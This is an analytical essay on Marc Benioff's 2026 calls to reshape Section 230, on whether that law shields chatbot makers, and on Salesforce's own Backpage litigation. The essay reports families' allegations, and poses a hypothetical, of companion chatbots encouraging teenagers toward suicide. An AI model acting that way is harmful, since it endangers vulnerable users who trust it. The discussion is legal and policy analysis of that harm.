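Benioff's charge was too strong in two respects. He stated as fact something that families had alleged but no court had found, and he spoke of "AI models" when the cases concerned particular chatbots from a few companies. "Models" was also slightly the wrong target. Garcia objected to decisions about a product, such as whom to market it to and what roles it could play, and another company could build on a similar model and decide differently. It would have been more accurate to say that several families had accused at least two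 companies of selling chatbots that encouraged their children to kill themselves, and that one of those companies had settled. That is still a serious charge, and it would have been enough for his argument.

The broad wording did not obviously serve Benioff's interests, since his attack on AI models in general included his own suppliers. Slackbot ran on Anthropic's model, Claude, and Salesforce owned about 1% of Anthropic and had announced a partnership with OpenAI the previous October. His choice of example was more convenient. On TBPN, on CNBC and on the panel, the company he named was Character.AI, and he did not mention the lawsuit against OpenAI in any of the quoted remarks.

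## What did he propose, and would it hold AI companies responsible?

Benioff made most of his 2026 proposals on the growth panel of 20 January, straight after accusing AI models of coaching children into suicide. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he called for "an era of responsibility" and said that Section 230, which generally shields online services from liability for what other people post, needed "to be reshaped". Otherwise, he thought, technology companies would escape responsibility for what AI did to families, as social media companies had. He wanted them held responsible for their output, as media companies are, and reminded Lacqua that she worked for Bloomberg and he owned *Time*. He also wanted companies and organisations to "invoke commissions", and borrowed the phrase "AI for good" from Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who was in the audience and runs the International Telecommunication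 Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology.

Benioff's call for Section 230 to be "reshaped" was milder than his call on CNN a year earlier to abolish it, and he did not say how it should change. Angelo nevertheless described his campaign as a "fight to repeal Section 230". Joly, the Canadian minister, asked Benioff how governments could protect children and democracy. He replied that when technology threatens the fabric of society, governments and bodies like the ITU "have to come in and say", but he broke off to remark that American technology companies hate regulation, and he never finished the sentence.

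Near the end, Lacqua asked the panellists which one policy they would put in place as head of state to secure sustainable growth. Benioff began with "the number one thing we're doing at Salesforce", which was getting humans and AI agents to work together. He said no agent was fully accurate, so it was important to "keep the human in the loop" and to put "those controls in place". He did not name a law, though the question was about growth and Lacqua had allowed only ninety seconds for it. But Thomas Buberl of Axa used his time to propose making a social media account as hard to open as a bank account.

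Keeping a human in the loop means a person checks or approves what an AI does. This is a sensible rule for an agent that handles a bank's customer complaints, because an employee can review the doubtful ones. It does little for a teenager alone with a companion chatbot, since nobody at the company reads the reply before the teenager does. A legislature could require companies to alert a person when a user talks about suicide, but Benioff did not suggest this. He also did not mention the companion chatbot law in his own state, California, which took effect that month. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

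Ruth Porat of Google replied that the company aimed to be "bold and responsible". She said "absolutely regulation is needed" in some areas to protect the most vulnerable, and that companies that ignored the harms "shouldn't actually have the license to pursue the upside". She spent most of her answer on AI's benefits, particularly the early detection of cancer, which she has survived twice, and did not mention Section 230. Benioff called her answer "very true". Agreement was fairly easy because neither had described any regulation. Digital Watch's automatic summary nevertheless presents them as disagreeing, with Benioff in favour of strict accountability and Porat preferring safeguards inside companies.

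### Who provides a chatbot's answer?

Reshaping Section 230 would make chatbot companies more responsible only if the law protects them now. Benioff assumed that it does, while Angelo wrote more cautiously that it "could". Three months earlier, in the same magazine, Nolan (2025) had suggested in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that chatbots might end the protection.

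*G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (Hamilton, 2023), a federal appeals court opinion in a suit against Benioff's own company, sets out three things a defendant must show to use the defence, and it must show all three. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from "another information content provider".

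Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that he is thinking of killing himself, the chatbot writes a reply that encourages him, and his parents sue. The company can probably show that it runs an interactive computer service. The two sides could dispute whether the suit treats it as a speaker, because the parents will say their complaint is about a badly designed product and the company will say it is about words. But the company also has to show that someone else provided the words, which is much harder because its own system wrote the reply.

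The statute makes this worse for the company, because it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who wrote the law with the Democrat Ron Wyden, argued that a company seeking immunity "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content, as quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Wyden agrees, according to Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Ashley Johnson, a policy analyst, likewise said in ITIF's *Generative AI tools like ChatGPT could test bounds of tech liability shield* (2023) that it would be very difficult for a company to argue that it did not contribute to content its own AI generated.

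Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for Section 230 protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She wrote that ChatGPT, like Google Search, is "entirely driven by third-party input" and produces nothing until a user prompts it. Reason (2023) found her argument persuasive.

Her argument works best when the user supplies the harmful part. If someone asks a chatbot to turn a false rumour about a neighbour into a poem, the libel is mostly the user's. The argument works badly for the boy, who supplied the subject but not the encouragement. The comparison with search seems to fail here. A search engine also needs a query, but it shows text that other people wrote. A chatbot writes its own answer, and the prompt explains why it answered but not why it gave that particular answer.

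A company might reply that other people wrote the text it trained the model on. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* lists the training data, the prompt and the algorithm among the things that determine an output. But learning from a text is different from passing it on, and a novelist who has read a great deal is still the author of her novels. The reply is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and Section 230 may well cover the quotation. Even then, the company could lose that protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential records, which the court refused to protect because the site had "contributed mightily to the unlawful conduct".

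Judges have said little about chatbots directly. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch said at a 2023 hearing that AI can generate content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", and suggested that the law would not protect such content, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. His remark was not a ruling, and the Court decided that case on other grounds. The opinions of Cox and Wyden do not bind judges either, because judges interpret the text Congress enacted, not its members' later recollections. Cox and Wyden themselves called AI "uncharted territory" in *The authors of Section 230* (2023). In January 2026, Reason still described the question as "hotly debated".

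I do not expect the shield to cover an answer like the one the boy received, and chatbot companies do not seem to have relied on it heavily.

The parties in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI argued mainly over free speech and product liability, rather than Section 230. AI companies may still use Section 230 as a defence, since a defendant can easily add it to others.

### What reform would add

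If Section 230 does not cover chatbots, repealing it would not expose their makers to any new liability. Even without Section 230's protection, the Congressional Research Service points out, a company is liable only if the plaintiff proves the underlying claim. Garcia would still have had to prove that Character.AI's product was defective and that the defect caused her son's death, and no change to Section 230 would have made either easier to prove.

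Reform could still save families a preliminary dispute, which can take years, over whether the law protects the company. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from that protection. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A similar bill would be close to what Benioff seemed to want, and it would also settle whether the law protects companies when their chatbots repeat someone else's words.

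His comparison with media companies could backfire, because American publishers are liable for libel but have strong free speech protections against most other claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom guide. Character.AI had argued that free speech protected its chatbot's output. A grieving parent would usually have a stronger case against the company as the maker of a defective product than as a publisher.

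Section 230 was still in force in the spring of 2026, but OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026) reported that judges had already become more open to claims about how companies design their products. In 2021, for example, an appeals court allowed a suit against Snapchat that linked deadly car crashes to a filter displaying the user's speed. Such claims avoid much of the argument about who wrote the content, and they apply to chatbots at least as well as to social media.

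### Salesforce's interests and the Backpage suits

Salesforce has argued for a broad reading of Section 230, the law that Benioff attacks. From 2013 it sold software and support to Backpage, a classified advertising site that the US government shut down in 2018 over sex trafficking. A trafficker advertised a girl known as G.G. on the site after she ran away from home at thirteen. She and her mother sued Salesforce for knowingly benefiting from Backpage's business. Salesforce replied that Section 230 gave it a complete defence, and a district judge agreed.

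The appeals court reversed that decision two to one in August 2023. Hamilton reasoned that the plaintiffs were suing Salesforce for its own conduct, such as designing custom software and helping Backpage grow, and that the company "was simply not involved in any publishing". The third judge disagreed about the trafficking statute.

A second appeals court rejected the defence in December 2024. Salesforce had argued that its only link to the victims was the advertisements, so the suits had to be about publishing. Morales (2024), in *A.B. v. Salesforce Inc*, wrote that this would extend the immunity beyond the law's wording, and that "any changes are for Congress, not the courts, to effectuate". Benioff could quote that line from the ruling against his company to support his own campaign.

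None of this proves that Salesforce did what the plaintiffs allege. Hamilton, ruling on a request for dismissal, wrote that the court did not vouch for the allegations. Salesforce denies the accusations and says it acted only as a software vendor, according to the Law.com report *'This Is Just a Delay'* (2026). Judges have since paused the suits, in Texas in October 2025 (Berg, 2025, *Salesforce Gets Sex-Trafficking Suit Paused For Criminal Case*) and in Illinois in March 2026. The pauses last until a related criminal case ends. The Illinois cases had been due for trial in September 2026.

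Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, noted the contrast between Benioff's views and his company's litigation. Goldman (2026), in *Salesforce Still Can’t Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*, added that Salesforce has won some of these suits with a Section 230 defence. He was writing about a different district judge's refusal to dismiss G.G.'s suit on 7 January 2026, thirteen days before Benioff spoke in Davos. Goldman thought the ruling went too far because it could make many vendors liable for providing standard services to customers whose businesses they cannot easily judge.

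That worry also applies to AI agents. Hamilton distinguished selling off-the-shelf software, which would not make a company a participant in its customer's business, from providing tailored software and continuing support, which could. Salesforce adapts its agents to each customer's business. It could be harmed if courts or legislatures held technology companies more responsible for what their products do.

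Other parts of his position suited Salesforce's interests better. Salesforce does not sell companion chatbots, so a rule aimed at them would affect it little, and "humans and agents together" is how it describes its own products. It also had a stake in Anthropic and a partnership with OpenAI. Self-interest probably explains his choice of examples and remedies better than it explains his dislike of Section 230, which his company has found useful.

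### The ITU commission

Benioff's January call for commissions was the first of his proposals to produce a result. On 1 July 2026, Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) announced the AI for Good Global Commission, with Benioff and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda as co-chairs and Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair. It had more than 40 founding members, including heads of state, chief executives and heads of UN agencies, according to Davison's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). They first met in Geneva on 8 July.

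The AI for Good Global Commission's main concerns are trust and access to AI, especially for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Its model is an earlier UN commission on broadband, which tracked progress, took part in policy debates and raised investment. In its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, the commission also promises to draw on lessons from social media policy, which is close to what Benioff had asked for in Davos. But a body of this kind can only make recommendations, which companies could ignore. It cannot fine a company or give a family the right to sue.

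Benioff said in his statement for the launch that AI's promise rested on both economic growth and "the foundation of trust". In January he had asked which of the two mattered more.

### "Regulate yourselves or get sued"

Benioff said more about responsibility in September, in a Fortune interview during Salesforce's Dreamforce conference (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). He dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity, which an Anthropic researcher's resignation had just brought back into the news. He said that society had to hold companies responsible for their technology "before people are hurt", but that the responsibility lay largely with the companies themselves. He thought they should anticipate possible harms and rank their values, so that they know which comes first in a conflict. He also suggested ranking companies by their ethics in a list like the Fortune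 500.

Benioff declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies. He pointed instead to product liability, comparing AI companies to carmakers whose vehicles malfunction.

Product liability is a better answer to the suicide cases than reforming Section 230. It deals with what a chatbot company itself does, and Judge Conway had already allowed Garcia to bring such a claim. It also requires no new statute, at least where courts accept that a chatbot is a product.

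The weakness of product liability is that a family can sue only after someone has been hurt. It prevents harm only if companies expect to pay damages and take care in advance. That works less well when the harm is hard to trace to the product, and hardly at all when the damage would exceed what any company could pay. Product liability therefore fits the views of someone who dismisses the largest dangers, as Benioff did in the same interview.

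The comparison with cars also supports more than Benioff concluded from it, because carmakers face lawsuits but governments also set safety standards for vehicles and license drivers. Benioff told Herrera that "only" the companies know what is going on in their laboratories, and concluded that they must hold themselves responsible. The same claim could equally support letting outsiders inspect the laboratories.

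The Business Index newsletter's *Marc Benioff Says AI Firms Should Regulate Themselves or Get Sued* (2026) presented his refusal to answer as a position. According to its summary, he wants AI companies to face liability lawsuits, "not new regulation". *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, went further and reported that he, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia preferred self-regulation to any legal constraint. That cannot be right about Benioff, because a product liability suit is a legal constraint.

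Another interview from the same conference gives some support to the newsletter's version. Huang had told the audience that AI needed no new laws, and a reporter asked Benioff what he thought. In ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026), he answered that it was "a very fluid moment" and that "we already have regulations around the models". He did not say which regulations he meant. He did not go as far as opposing new regulations, but in January he had called Character.AI's product "unregulated" and told CNBC that there had to be some regulation.
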